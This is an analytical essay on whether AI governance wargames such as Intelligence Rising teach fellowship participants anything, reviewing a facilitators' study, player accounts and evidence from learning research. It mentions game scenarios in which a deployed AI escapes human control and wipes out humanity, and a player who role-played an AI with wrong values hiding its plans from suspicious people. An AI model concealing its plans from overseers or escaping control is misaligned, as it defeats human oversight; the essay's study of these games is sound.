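*Why Wargaming Works* (2011), which McGrady wrote with Peter Perla, another American wargame designer, is the best-known argument for wargames as a way of learning. Players live through a story that they partly write themselves, which the paper argues is closer to real experience than reading a novel is. They feel responsible for what happens, so they are more likely to absorb it and let it change how they think, for better or worse.

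Many teachers who use games also draw on the educational theorist David Kolb, who in 1984 described learning from experience as a cycle. A person does something, thinks about what happened, draws a general idea from it and then tries the idea out. For example, a fellow playing the US government might announce export controls without warning its allies, who then sell China the same equipment. In the debrief, the fellow concludes that controls need the allies' support. They can test that idea only if they play again, as they can in a fellowship with several exercises, like the Convergence Fellowship. A single-afternoon exercise usually ends after the third step.

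Playing a role may also help a fellow understand the people they will one day negotiate with. Someone playing China's government has to find a reason for its actions that would make sense to China's leaders. An American fellow may notice that a measure they thought of as defensive looks like an attack to the other side. However, the fellow is still guessing what China's leaders think. If they know little about China, they may just act out a stereotype, and the other players may mistake it for insight.

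Games also force players to commit to a decision. In a seminar, a fellow can say that whether to nationalise an AI company depends on the circumstances, which is often the most sensible answer, but in a game they have ten minutes to decide. A fellow who chooses nationalisation may discover that they don't know which law permits it, who would run the company afterwards or whether its researchers would stay. A good seminar leader could ask the same questions, but the fellow might not feel the need for answers.

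None of this shows that a game teaches more than the alternatives. In 2023, ERA's fellows rated their gain in knowledge at about 8.4 out of 10 on average, and many credited the reading groups and opening workshops. Their ratings may partly reflect how much they enjoyed the summer, but talks and reading seem to convey knowledge well enough. The fellows rated their gain in research skills lower, at 7.1, and a wargame is unlikely to help much with those skills.

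Any advantage games have over talks is probably in practising decisions and negotiations, and even there a talk can be a strong alternative. ERA's 2023 fellows had a negotiation session with Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO who had led the American side in nuclear arms talks with Russia. An hour with her may well teach a fellow more about treaties than four hours of bargaining with other beginners. The best use of a game might be to let fellows try out what she told them.

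### The intended lessons

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says that one function of Intelligence Rising is to teach players key lessons from research on AI governance. The table below lists five lessons that designers of these games hope to teach, the part of the game meant to teach each one, and a reasonable test of whether a fellow has learned it.

| Lesson | What happens in play | What would show learning |
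|---|---|---|
| One actor's results depend on what the others do | Teams commit to their actions before seeing anyone else's, and the facilitator resolves them together | When planning export controls, the fellow considers how China, allies and chip makers would respond |
| Plans often fail | Dice, secret actions and injects upset them | The fellow prepares a fallback and gives realistic odds that the first plan will work |
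| Events can move faster than institutions | Each round covers months or years, but teams have only minutes to plan | The fellow finds out before a crisis who has the authority to act and how long it would take |
| Weak cyber security can cost a company its lead | A rival can break in and copy its research | The fellow plans for security from the start of an AI project and says which attackers it should stop |
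| Agreements are hard to make and keep | Teams can cheat on a treaty in secret | The fellow's draft agreement says who inspects what and how the parties respond to a violation |

Tests like these work best some weeks after the game, with no reminder of it. A fellow whose company has just lost its research to hackers will naturally say that cyber security matters. That shows they remember the afternoon, but not that they will think of security when writing a policy six months later. It would also help to compare players with fellows who took the same classes but didn't play, because the classes cover many of the same points as the game. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk collects surveys before and after play, as well as facilitators' observations. These can show whether someone's views changed that day, but they don't show transfer, the use of the lesson in later work.

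Learning that plans fail is useful, but a fellow who becomes less confident about everything may not have better judgement. Good judgement here means being calibrated, so that things a person calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Suppose a fellow gives ten plans an 80% chance each and eight succeed. If a game then leads the fellow to give similar plans a 50% chance, and eight out of ten still succeed, the fellow has become less accurate. A forecasting workshop, like the one at ERA, might teach calibration better, because participants can make dozens of predictions and check them against what happened.

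The lesson about speed is harder to assess. After an afternoon playing a game in which superhuman AI arrives within ten years, a fellow may feel that it really will. Intelligence Rising's designers partly want this, but they also chose how fast AI improves in the game, so a sceptic could reasonably call it persuasion. The safer lesson, which fellows can learn without changing their forecasts, is that if AI improves this quickly, a government that starts looking for legal powers during a crisis will be too late.

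Making advanced AI feel plausible also matters less for fellows than for players such as defence officials, because most people who apply for an AI safety fellowship already think very powerful AI is plausible. A defence official may never have taken the idea seriously, and even one afternoon of treating it as real could change which reports they read and which meetings they attend.

Players could easily pick up a cruder lesson about cyber security or treaties instead of the useful one, since both fit what happened in the game and the cruder one takes less thought. A fellow might conclude that China will always steal an AI company's models, rather than that the company should protect them, or that treaties are pointless, rather than that they need inspections.

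### How players learn the wrong thing

A mistaken ruling can cause negative learning, but players can also learn a false lesson when every ruling is reasonable, because they usually play the game only once.

The earlier example of a four-party treaty with about a 41% chance of holding shows how this could happen. If many groups of fellows played under these odds, about 41% would see the treaty hold and might conclude that such agreements work, while the other 59% would see someone cheat and might conclude that they don't. Neither conclusion would describe the odds, which were the same for every group.

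If a group plays twice, the chance that both games end the same way is 0.41² + 0.59², or about 52%, so the second game would seem to confirm the first in just over half of the groups. Players would need many more games to estimate the odds well, and even then they would learn only the odds that the designers assumed.

The features that make games memorable can make these mistakes hard to undo. Perla and McGrady's argument applies to false lessons as much as true ones, since a player who feels betrayed by a treaty may remember the feeling long after forgetting the facilitator's explanation. Organisers can make this worse by the way they introduce a game. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* tells players that the game will expose them to dynamics and decisions "representative of the future of AI tech development", and a newcomer who believes this has little reason to question what happens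 in the game.

A good debrief covers what players learned as well as what happened in the game. After revealing the secret actions, the facilitator can ask each player for one thing they think they learned, then trace it to what produced it in the game. If it came from a hurried ruling or a limit in the rules, the lesson may still be true, but the player now knows it needs other evidence.

Organisers sometimes treat even the first step as optional. In *AGI development role-playing game*, for example, they can choose whether to tell players about the secret actions at the end. Players who aren't told might never find out that another team sabotaged their research, and could go home believing that the research was a bad idea.

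Even a careful debrief has limits. Facilitators can't correct a mistake they share, players may not mention the lesson that affected them most, and everyone is tired after several hours of play. A class a few days later gives people time to check facts and may bring in an expert who had no part in the rulings. The Convergence Fellowship has a class four days after its opening exercise that could serve this purpose. But the fellowship ends after the matrix games in July, with only a reception and dinner to follow them, so the organisers have no later class in which to correct a false idea about how wars over superintelligence begin.

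### What a game costs

A fellowship with 24 places needs two sessions of Intelligence Rising, because each session takes at most about 12 players. The figures below compare this with a 90-minute seminar in two groups of 12 and with a written scenario that is assumed to take two hours to read. They exclude preparation.

| Format for 24 fellows | Fellows' time | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 96 hours | 8 hours |
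| Seminar | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Written scenario | 48 hours | none |
| Written scenario, then seminar | 84 hours | 3 hours |

It is fairer to compare a game with reading a scenario and then discussing it than with a seminar alone, which takes less time. Reading and discussing a scenario takes fellows almost as long as the game. The main difference is that the game takes five more hours of staff time. If it teaches fellows anything about making decisions that the discussion doesn't, it could easily be worth those hours.

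Finding a qualified facilitator is harder than finding time for a game. Many researchers could lead a seminar on export controls, but far fewer could improvise plausible responses from Beijing, Washington and two companies within 20 minutes. Only three people ran the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues review. ERA already worries that speakers will have less time to spare as the number of fellowships grows, and facilitators are presumably much scarcer than speakers. Distance makes the shortage worse. ERA held many of its talks online at almost no cost, but Intelligence Rising's facilitators found the game's story harder to follow online.

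Larger games take less staff time per player. All 24 fellows could play something like The Endgame together in 90 minutes, no longer than the seminar takes. But the facilitator would have even less time to think about each ruling and would make more mistakes. The fellowship could use some of the saved time for a longer debrief, though in a single debrief for 24 people, each would have little chance to speak.

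Software could remove the need for a facilitator. *Rehearsing the Future* presents a single-player game about misinformation during an election, in which an AI system writes the story, plays the other characters and decides what the player's choices lead to. The game is meant to show players how one action can set off a chain of others. A fellow could play it ten times in a week and see ten different outcomes, which would help with the problem of drawing a lesson from a single game. But an AI system would be playing the politicians they bargained with, and there would be no other players to tell them when its portrayal was wrong.

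## What facilitators and players report

Fellowships have published very little about what happens in their own games, so the fullest record comes from the people who run Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues review 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, in a study released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Futures* in 2025. They wanted to know what kept happening in the games, what policymakers should learn from it, and how running the games had changed their own views.

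### How the facilitators compiled their findings

The team encouraged its facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing what happened at the start, in the middle, late in the game and at the end. They also recorded how prominent each of eleven themes was, such as spying or military threats. The facilitators completed the form for 17 games (40%). For about a quarter of the games, they had also written a report for the client. Otherwise they had to rely on memory, and the earliest games had taken place nearly four years earlier.

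Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run any of the games, organised the review. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher then separately listed their answers to the study's questions. Saeri led a joint session in which the three sorted their answers into groups and discussed what each group meant. The answers about recurring behaviour formed twelve groups.

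Writing separate lists stops the most confident person from settling the result, but the three people who wrote them had designed the game together and compared notes for years, so they were not independent observers. By their own list, 33 of the 43 games also had only one facilitator, so nobody else on the team could check that person's memory of those games.

The study contains few numbers. It says that things happened in "most games" or "quite a few games", and readers can't tell whether "quite a few" means eight or twenty. The paper could have used the forms to give at least a rough tally for 17 games.

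About half the games had paying clients, and the facilitators received a fixed fee for these, though they often waived it. Their beliefs are probably a bigger source of bias than the money. They built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so they may remember a game that ended in catastrophe better than one that ended uneventfully.

### What kept happening

Theft of AI research was among the most common events. In a typical case, the Chinese government secretly breaks into Alphabet's systems, watches its research and copies it. Teams also use older methods, such as bribing a rival's researchers. Surprisingly often, one side leads in research late in the game while the other leads in hacking, so the research leader can lose its advantage on the last turn, even when companies and governments have combined their defences. Players who neglected security may learn only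 then that their research has been helping their rivals.

The rules make theft attractive because a single successful break-in can give a team research that would otherwise take it several turns, and the team can keep the attempt secret. The game therefore can't show how often real states will steal AI models. Research such as RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, cited in the preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, is a better basis for judging the threat.

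Teams also tend to form blocs along national lines. Players representing the Chinese government and Tencent often spend most of the game planning together at the same table, even though the facilitator introduced them as separate teams. The US government, by contrast, may spend its early turns persuading American companies to cooperate, and they often want something in return, such as lighter regulation. American companies also act behind their government's back much more often than Chinese ones do.

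The scoring doesn't obviously explain this pattern, because a company that serves its government may be helping another team to win. The choice of teams probably explains some of it, since with two governments and one company from each country, there are few other ways to pair up. The players' assumptions about China matter too. Most players came from Europe or North America, and the facilitators found them more comfortable in Western roles but weren't sure that they played those roles more accurately. The pattern is decent evidence that educated Westerners expect Chinese companies to obey Beijing, but it doesn't show whether the companies would.

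Companies in the game spend much of their negotiating time telling both governments how dangerous AI could be, while assigning most of their researchers to making it more capable. Near the end, they rush to research the safety technologies they have missed or try to get governments to pay for them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this hypocritical.

The game also rewards teams for leaving safety research to others. Safety research takes researchers away from the race, but every team benefits from it, since one unsafe system ruins the outcome for everyone. Real companies face a similar temptation, which is a good reason to include it in a training game. But real companies also have employees who might resign, customers who might leave and courts that might hold them liable, and these pressures exist in the game only if a player or the facilitator thinks of them.

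Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI development or pursue it jointly. In those games, at least one party usually cheated, most often a team with plenty of research talent. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. This pattern may rest on no more than a handful of games. In some games, the facilitator's defection check may also have prompted players to think of cheating when they had never considered it.

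Governments were slow and mostly reacted to problems. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or getting close to AGI. Global stability could fall from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Besides the limit on actions, the timing of the game's "concerns" holds governments back. Concerns appear only after the technologies that cause them, so a government team that responds to what it sees will always be late.

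In the game, governments that took strong action on AI safety early sometimes lost interest and moved on to other goals, and the authors worry that real governments could become complacent in the same way. This behavior is harder to trace to the rules than the other observations, but it may still partly be an effect of the game, because a team with two actions per turn has to drop something whenever it takes up something new. The authors also cite the history of cars and social media to support the general claim that regulation lags behind technology, and that history is stronger evidence than anything the players did.

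The table below lists six other patterns and the features of the game that could have produced them.

| What tended to happen | How often | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Several teams reach the most advanced AI on the last turn | Often | A published breakthrough helps every team, and the facilitator can introduce one |
| The side that is behind attacks the leader | Quite a few games | If the leader succeeds, everyone else loses the game |
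| China invades Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories | About a third of the most recent games | Research depends on chips, and force is one way to get them |
| A change from a Democratic to a Republican president disrupts agreements with other countries | Usually | Dice bring in the new president, and players invent the new policies |
| American companies build autonomous weapons in return for government resources | Quite a few games | The companies have research talent that the government lacks |
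| At least one team champions AI safety | Almost every game | Many players already care about it, and a good reputation can raise soft power |

The pattern about presidents looks especially weak. The facilitators found that even American players were poor at switching from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. Players also portrayed new Republican presidents in very different ways. The authors take this as a sign of how uncertain the real outcome would be, but it could equally mean the players didn't know how such a president would think.

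The authors defend the game's realism mainly by noting that at least 39 of the 43 games included some players with expert knowledge. That count is generous, because it includes people still training to enter the field. The authors could say for only ten games that most players already worked in AI development or governance. They recruited mainly by word of mouth, and all five conference games took place at events run by the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. They acknowledge this too, and would like other teams to build games about AI and compare the results.

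In the Washington exercise described in *Could a Single Rogue AI Destroy Humanity*, governments cooperated to shut down a rogue AI, while governments in Intelligence Rising rarely keep a treaty. The exercise is only one game, but it suggests that how much players race or cooperate depends heavily on the situation the designers put them in.

### Nobody chose to wait

Facilitators nearly always offered teams the chance to delay deploying the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed over imminent safety concerns, even though some players had spent hours telling everyone else how important safety was.

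This is the study's most striking result, especially because the players already worried about AI risk. Such people should be more willing to wait than the average executive, so their decision to go ahead could be read as a sign that real companies would do the same.

The facilitator's influence doesn't obviously explain these choices either. Facilitators ask some teams whether they want to cheat on a treaty and nearly all deploying teams whether they want to wait. Teams often agree to cheat but never to wait, so the suggestion alone can't account for their choices. Cheating and refusing to wait do both bring a team closer to winning.

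But caution, as well as ambition, could lead a team to refuse to wait. In an invented example, a company thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and that another year of work would raise this to 95%. Its rival has a system with only a 60% chance and may deploy first. If the company waits, the chance of a good outcome rises to 95% if the rival also waits, but falls to 60% if the rival deploys. Waiting therefore improves the odds only if the company thinks the rival is more than about 57% likely to wait (0.57 × 95% + 0.43 × 60% ≈ 80%). Below that, a company that cares only about safety might still deploy.

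Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't separate the teams that feared a careless rival from those that just wanted to win. If fear is the problem, a fellow should work on ways for companies to verify that others have stopped, but if it's ambition, penalties for reckless deployment might help more.

The authors also don't say how many teams faced the decision, and some never did because their games ended in other ways. If 20 teams faced it and none delayed, a true delay rate as high as 14% would still be compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level, if we treat their decisions as independent. With 43 teams, the limit would be about 7%. These figures describe people playing this game near the end of a long afternoon, when a delay might mean going home without finding out what happens.

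Some teams slowed down earlier, but none showed restraint at the last step. The authors report that pausing AI development before AGI often prevented a catastrophe, although they think such caution may be less realistic. Games also tended to go better when states shared research or worked together on safety.

A journalist saw much the same ending at a session in Paris, which was not one of the 43 games. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers playing, with Gruetzemacher facilitating. An hour in, the US team blocked all chip exports to China, and Gruetzemacher told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

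The article's full text, reposted as *Beyond human control*, describes how the game ended. With human-level AI within reach, no team spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned the players that a catastrophe was then only a matter of time and that they would have a better chance if they worked together, but they kept racing. One team eventually deployed a system without being sure it was safe, and the AI escaped human control and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

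The warning makes it hard to argue that the facilitator talked these players into racing. The players chose to take the risk, but the ending, in which an unsafe AI invented nanotechnology and killed everyone, came from the game. The article notes that the rules assume powerful AI will arrive soon and will probably be dangerous.

### Changed minds

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they were surprised by how much players' beliefs could change in one session. The game made it acceptable to discuss transformative AI among people who might otherwise have thought the subject too speculative for work. Players arrived fairly confident about how AI would develop and became less so. Seeing other teams wreck their plans made them humbler about planning, and they gained a better sense of why a government or company might act as it does. Many came to think that cyber security and computing power mattered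 more than they had realised.

Players' worries also changed during play. In the first two turns they tended to talk about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later about catastrophe. The paper presents this as evidence that the game widens people's view of the risks. But the technology tree has propaganda tools near the bottom and AGI at the top, so players following the game would have changed topics even if their view of the risks had not widened.

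Players particularly resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The paper discusses this under the heading of common misconceptions. It allows that the players may have understood markets correctly, but it also suggests a failure of imagination and mentions the East India Company as a precedent. This approach makes it easy to count agreement with the designers as learning and disagreement as a blind spot.

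The authors describe these as impressions from talking to players during and just after the games, and say that a separate study using surveys and interviews was under way. Facilitators are well placed to notice when players become excited or subdued, but they see them when the experience is freshest and may never see them again. Some players may also exaggerate what they have learned out of politeness to the facilitator.

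The facilitators are better placed to report on their own views. After four years, they were much more worried that a race for AI could lead to war. They all expected the world to be dramatically different within 10 or 20 years, and had swung between optimism and pessimism about that change. They had also concluded that changing how companies and governments develop AI would require changing their incentives as well as giving them more information.

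It is hard to know how much of this came from the games. ChatGPT came out in the middle of the period, and all three facilitators also studied AI outside the game. They say that some of their readiness to believe in very fast progress may have come from their other research.

The facilitators became more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They think losing a race while keeping your independence is better than a global catastrophe, which is a value judgement that doesn't depend on the games. But their change of mind also depends heavily on what players did. They report that players acting as China's government took AI safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States. Most of these players were Westerners, and many were already concerned about AI safety, so they may have played the kind of Chinese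 government that they would like to exist.

A similar problem affects the paper's recommendation that governments prepare options for nationalising AI companies, with strong safeguards, before they need them. In the games, nationalisation was one of the best ways to stop teams working against each other. But the facilitators decided what happened when a government took over a company, and they didn't all decide the same way. The advice may be sensible, but it needs support from law and economic history.

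Press coverage of the study was less careful than the study itself. Axios wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but games whose rules reward racing can't validate that alarm. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to run the game for members of the Trump administration to help them see the need for coordination. In Paris, he said he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". A game can give players that sense whether or not the danger is as great as he believes.

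### What players say themselves

The facilitator of one online game of Intelligence Rising and the players of the United States, China and Alphabet wrote an account of it afterward. The US team spent the equivalent of six years negotiating a treaty to stop nearly all research on more capable AI and make safety research public. China signed it while secretly building up a large advantage in cyber power. Alarmed by this, the US team agreed to let Alphabet break the treaty by researching cyber weapons. Alphabet went much further and openly started work on AGI. China attacked the company's headquarters, the United States responded with nuclear weapons, and a coalition led by China won the game.

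The US player found it unnerving how easily they had given up on cooperation once they had a slim chance of winning. When Alphabet went too far, the US player had already used both actions and spent the remaining two minutes unable to think of a response. Afterwards they felt a regret that a seminar on treaties would probably not have produced, and felt for the first time that a disaster might be decided in a few minutes like these.

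The other accounts show that those two minutes had little to do with international politics, and that the nuclear war began partly because the Alphabet player was confused about the rules. The player had wanted to work on AGI in secret but hadn't understood how secret actions worked. They also thought one research project would be enough to build it, but another step remained. The facilitator wrote afterwards that announcing the violation openly was unrealistic.

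The China player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list attacks by the side that is behind as a recurring pattern, and here the facilitator helped cause one. The remark may have been fair, since Alphabet had just openly broken a treaty. But a summary of the game would include China's attack and leave out the facilitator's remark.

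The China player had played before and used that experience well. In a revised draft of the treaty, they left out a line that would have committed China to not hacking anyone and to giving up a point of cyber power. The US player signed in a hurry without noticing. The China player concluded that leaders who hide their intentions can outmanoeuvre leaders who are open about them. They also thought they had paid more attention to China's image abroad than its real politicians would, since those politicians worry more about keeping their positions at home.

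The US player was also unsure about their own role, and kept switching between acting as a real administration might and acting as an altruist who had somehow got into government. They realised that someone who cared enough about humanity's survival shouldn't mind which team won, but by their own account they wanted a fun, competitive game, so they didn't play that way. Other players may have felt the same without saying so.

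The winning coalition then spent years checking its AI before fully deploying it. This seems to conflict with the claim that no team ever delayed for safety, though both may be true, because China had already beaten its rivals and perhaps faced no immediate danger. This game may also not be among the paper's 43. But if it is, the paper's most striking finding depends on a narrow definition of delay or on an imperfect memory.

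Adler played the AI in the AI Futures exercise, a role most players never try. He already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, but he says the game gave him an interesting view of what it is like to try to succeed as an AI with the wrong values. Someone who has had to hide a plan from suspicious people may well be better at guessing where a real AI system would hide one.

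But dice rolls had set his character's values, so his experience isn't evidence that companies will build such an AI, though it can help people imagine what one might do.

*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* reports that the player who had tried both The Endgame and an AI Futures exercise thought they had "maybe" learned about as much from each. The AI Futures game took more than four times as long.

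The remark is tentative, and the player ended it with a question mark. They didn't say what they had learned from either game. The order in which they played could also matter, because players have less left to learn from a second game on the same subject. Gruetzemacher told Axios that Intelligence Rising can be cut to about three hours, but that his team had tried hard to make it even shorter and "it just doesn't work". Both could be right, because he was judging whether the game still worked and the player was judging what they took away from it. Testing what players knew before and after each game would be more informative than either opinion.

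The game designer who played The Endgame was new to AI safety and, a month before writing about the game, had not fully understood how serious the problem was. The game stayed on their mind for days, and they hoped to test their own successor to it by the middle of 2026. Intelligence Rising had a similar effect on the player who wrote *AGI development role-playing game*. Both players enjoyed their game enough to put many hours of unpaid work into the subject, but that work was making another game, so it is little evidence of how they would handle a real treaty or export ban.

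## What surveys and controlled studies show about learning

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a controlled study of whether AI wargames teach their players anything. The most relevant work, an evaluation of Intelligence Rising, doesn't appear to be out yet. It is by Lara Mani, who studies the communication of catastrophic risks at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and her colleagues. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described it as forthcoming in 2024 and again in the journal version of their paper in February 2025. The Centre still says that papers based on its surveys of players "will be published shortly". Academic publishing is slow, so the delay doesn't suggest that the results were bad. But the evaluation won't be fully independent, because Mani helped design the online version of the game.

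It may also measure something other than judgement. The University of Cambridge's staff profile *Dr Lara Mani* describes research into which messages and methods make people more aware of global catastrophic risks. Raising awareness is one aim of Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game. Its *Trustees' Report* (2024) lists another aim, equipping decision-makers to make good decisions, which a survey of awareness wouldn't measure.

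No fellowship or course seems to have published a before-and-after survey of a wargame either, though some could have done so fairly easily. The Centre says that successive cohorts of AI PhD students have played Intelligence Rising, and that the designers simplified parts of the game partly to make it easier to evaluate. A course that repeats every year could use the game in some years and a seminar in others, and give every cohort the same test.

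The closest evidence so far comes from a game about AI ethics, a public talk about AI risk, and studies of games in other subjects.

### A megagame about AI ethics

In *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, Palha, Bouwer and colleagues surveyed people who had just played Age of Intelligence, a four-hour megagame, at a university in Amsterdam. Teams played nations and companies, and other players were journalists or activists. For example, a nation with an ageing population might buy a system for monitoring patients at home, and the company selling it would have to explain how it would protect the patients' data. Facilitators judged each plan and rolled dice for the result.

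Thirty people took part and 28 answered the questionnaire. None said they had learned a lot about AI and ethics. Eleven said they had learned something, ten a little and seven nothing.

That is a modest gain for four hours of play, especially as many of the same people found the game fun or immersive. One "had a blast", but others were overwhelmed, or froze because they could do anything and didn't know what to do. Players were most engaged when dealing with one another, which is a good reason to play a megagame but doesn't mean they were learning about AI.

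Many of the players already knew the material. The questionnaire asked whether they could now describe various ethical issues, and one possible answer was that they could already do so before the game. The table gives some of the results, with the paper's percentages converted into numbers of people.

| What the player can describe or explain | Already could | Can after playing | Still can't |
|---|---|---|---|
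| An environmental issue | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| A privacy or data issue | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| A transparency issue | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| An accountability issue | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| A fairness issue | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Solutions that might reduce the ethical risks | 9 | 6 | 13 |

Of the 13 people who couldn't describe an environmental issue before the game, 11 said they could afterwards. But only 6 of the 19 who couldn't explain any solutions said they had learned to. If these answers are right, the game was better at teaching people about problems than about solutions. Fellows who already worry about AI mostly need help with solutions.

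The answers may be wrong, because nobody asked the players to describe an issue. At least three of the 28 had also been facilitators, whose afternoon was quite different. People are also poor judges of how much they have learned. In a 2019 experiment with physics students at Harvard, Deslauriers and colleagues found that students in active classes scored higher on a test than students who sat through polished lectures, but felt they had learned less. The Amsterdam players may therefore have learned more than they thought. Self-reports can be wrong in either direction, so a good evaluation needs a test.

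Other evaluations of similar games are even weaker. *AgentBnB* (2025) describes an online cybersecurity exercise that its designers tested on four volunteers, two of whom had no cybersecurity experience. The volunteers played for about an hour, then completed a questionnaire about what they thought they had learned. Four people's impressions are almost no evidence that an exercise teaches anything, though they can help a designer find confusing screens.

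A larger project ran the same AI megagame in Britain and Australia in early 2026 and collected data in both countries. *Gaming Ethics Across Borders*, a summary by the project's funder, RAi UK, says that players consistently reported thinking more critically about issues such as trust and fairness. It gives no figures and mentions no comparison group that learned about the same topics another way. The summary also says that the project "demonstrated" the potential of megagames, but that is a strong word for evidence based on self-reports.

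*"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) offers a better model for measuring learning. Before and after playing six seven-minute rounds, its players answered seven open questions about how AI image generators behave. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they showed an accurate understanding, a flawed one or none. This method can detect negative learning, because a player who knew nothing before the game and was confidently wrong afterwards would move from "none" to "flawed". On a questionnaire like the Amsterdam one, the same player would report having learned something.

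Organisers of an AI wargame could use the same method. Before and after play, fellows might write a paragraph on who in the US government could order a company to stop training an AI model, and a lawyer could grade both answers. Some of any improvement might come from having seen the question before, so the organisers would need a comparison group that answered it twice without playing.

### What an hour's talk does to opinions

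The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, one of Deslauriers' co-authors, has also measured how a public event on 11 March 2026 changed people's views of AI risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The event is a useful comparison for games because nobody played a role or made a decision, so it shows how far opinions can move without a game.

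In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges. About 180 people attended; 129 answered before the event and 113 after it, and the researchers could match both answers for 89.

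The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose by about six percentage points. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. How much they already knew about the arguments made a large difference:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
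|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The paper's abstract contrasts the top and bottom rows, which makes the experts seem to move in the opposite direction. But 20% of ten experts is two people, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge is weak evidence of a trend. The result for newcomers is firmer, though it still comes from nine people out of 15.

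The event had no comparison group, the speaker was one of the paper's two authors, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they found the talk unconvincing, the average change among those who stayed overstates the talk's effect on the whole audience. People may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, though the survey was anonymous.

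If the newcomers did change their minds, they may have been right to, since someone who has never heard a good argument for a risk should often take it more seriously after hearing one. But the survey results don't distinguish people who weighed Soares' argument against Kestin's objections from people who were persuaded by a speaker's confidence, because both give the same answer.

Before the event, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates. Afterwards, people less familiar with the subject tended to give higher ones, so the event moved newcomers' estimates away from those of the experts. It would be odd to count this change as learning without some reason to think the newcomers' new estimates were more accurate. But the change doesn't prove that newcomers got worse at judging the risk, since the experts were few, rated their own expertise, and could be wrong.

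The newcomers also became more confident, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and higher confidence as further evidence that people updated their beliefs. This is reasonable, but people can become surer of false beliefs as easily as true ones. Intelligence Rising's facilitators thought their players became less confident about how AI would develop. If so, a game might do something useful that a talk doesn't, and the organisers could check this by adding a question about confidence to their surveys.

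Forecasts of human extinction are a poor test of judgement because nobody can check them soon. Organisers could instead ask fellows to forecast events that will be settled within a year, such as whether a particular export rule will take effect. They could score these forecasts and see whether fellows who played the wargame were more accurate than those who didn't. They could also ask fellows for the best argument against their own view. A fellow who can now explain what would change their estimate of the risk has probably learned more, even if the estimate hasn't moved, than one who has doubled theirs and can't say why.

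Changing opinions also takes little time. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that after three minutes of educational material, 79% of respondents said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 80% were more supportive of federal regulation. A four-hour wargame that did no more than this would be very inefficient. Most fellows probably resemble the people at Harvard who already knew a great deal about the subject, and three-quarters of that group left with the same estimate they had when they arrived.

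### Controlled studies of other games

Researchers in other fields have often compared games with ordinary teaching. They usually report the difference between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations means that the average person in the game group outscored about 62% of the comparison group. This effect is small to moderate, but worth having if the game takes no more time or money than the lesson it replaces.

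Traci Sitzmann's 2011 meta-analysis (a study that statistically combines the results of earlier ones) covered 65 samples, totaling 6,476 trainees, in research on computer-based simulation games for training adults. Compared with people taught in other ways, those who played scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on factual knowledge, 0.37 higher on knowing how to carry out a task, and 0.22 higher on tests of what they remembered later. The largest effect, 0.52, was on self-efficacy, trainees' confidence that they could do what they had been taught.

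So the games raised confidence more than knowledge. This is fine for a trainee who knows the material but is afraid to use it, though more worrying for a fellow who feels ready to advise on a treaty after one afternoon's game.

Sitzmann also found strong signs of publication bias. Studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published, so the true effects are probably smaller than reported. Players learned more than comparison groups taught passively, such as through lectures, but less than groups that learned actively. This matters for fellowships because the obvious alternative to a wargame is a seminar in which a dozen people argue about a case, and Sitzmann's findings give little reason to expect a game to teach more than a good seminar.

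Wouters and colleagues found a similar overall effect in 2013 for serious games, meaning games designed to teach. Across 77 comparisons with 5,547 learners, players scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on learning than people taught conventionally, and 0.36 higher on later tests. They were not significantly more motivated, which is surprising because designers often defend games by saying that people enjoy them. Perhaps students enjoy a game less once it is compulsory.

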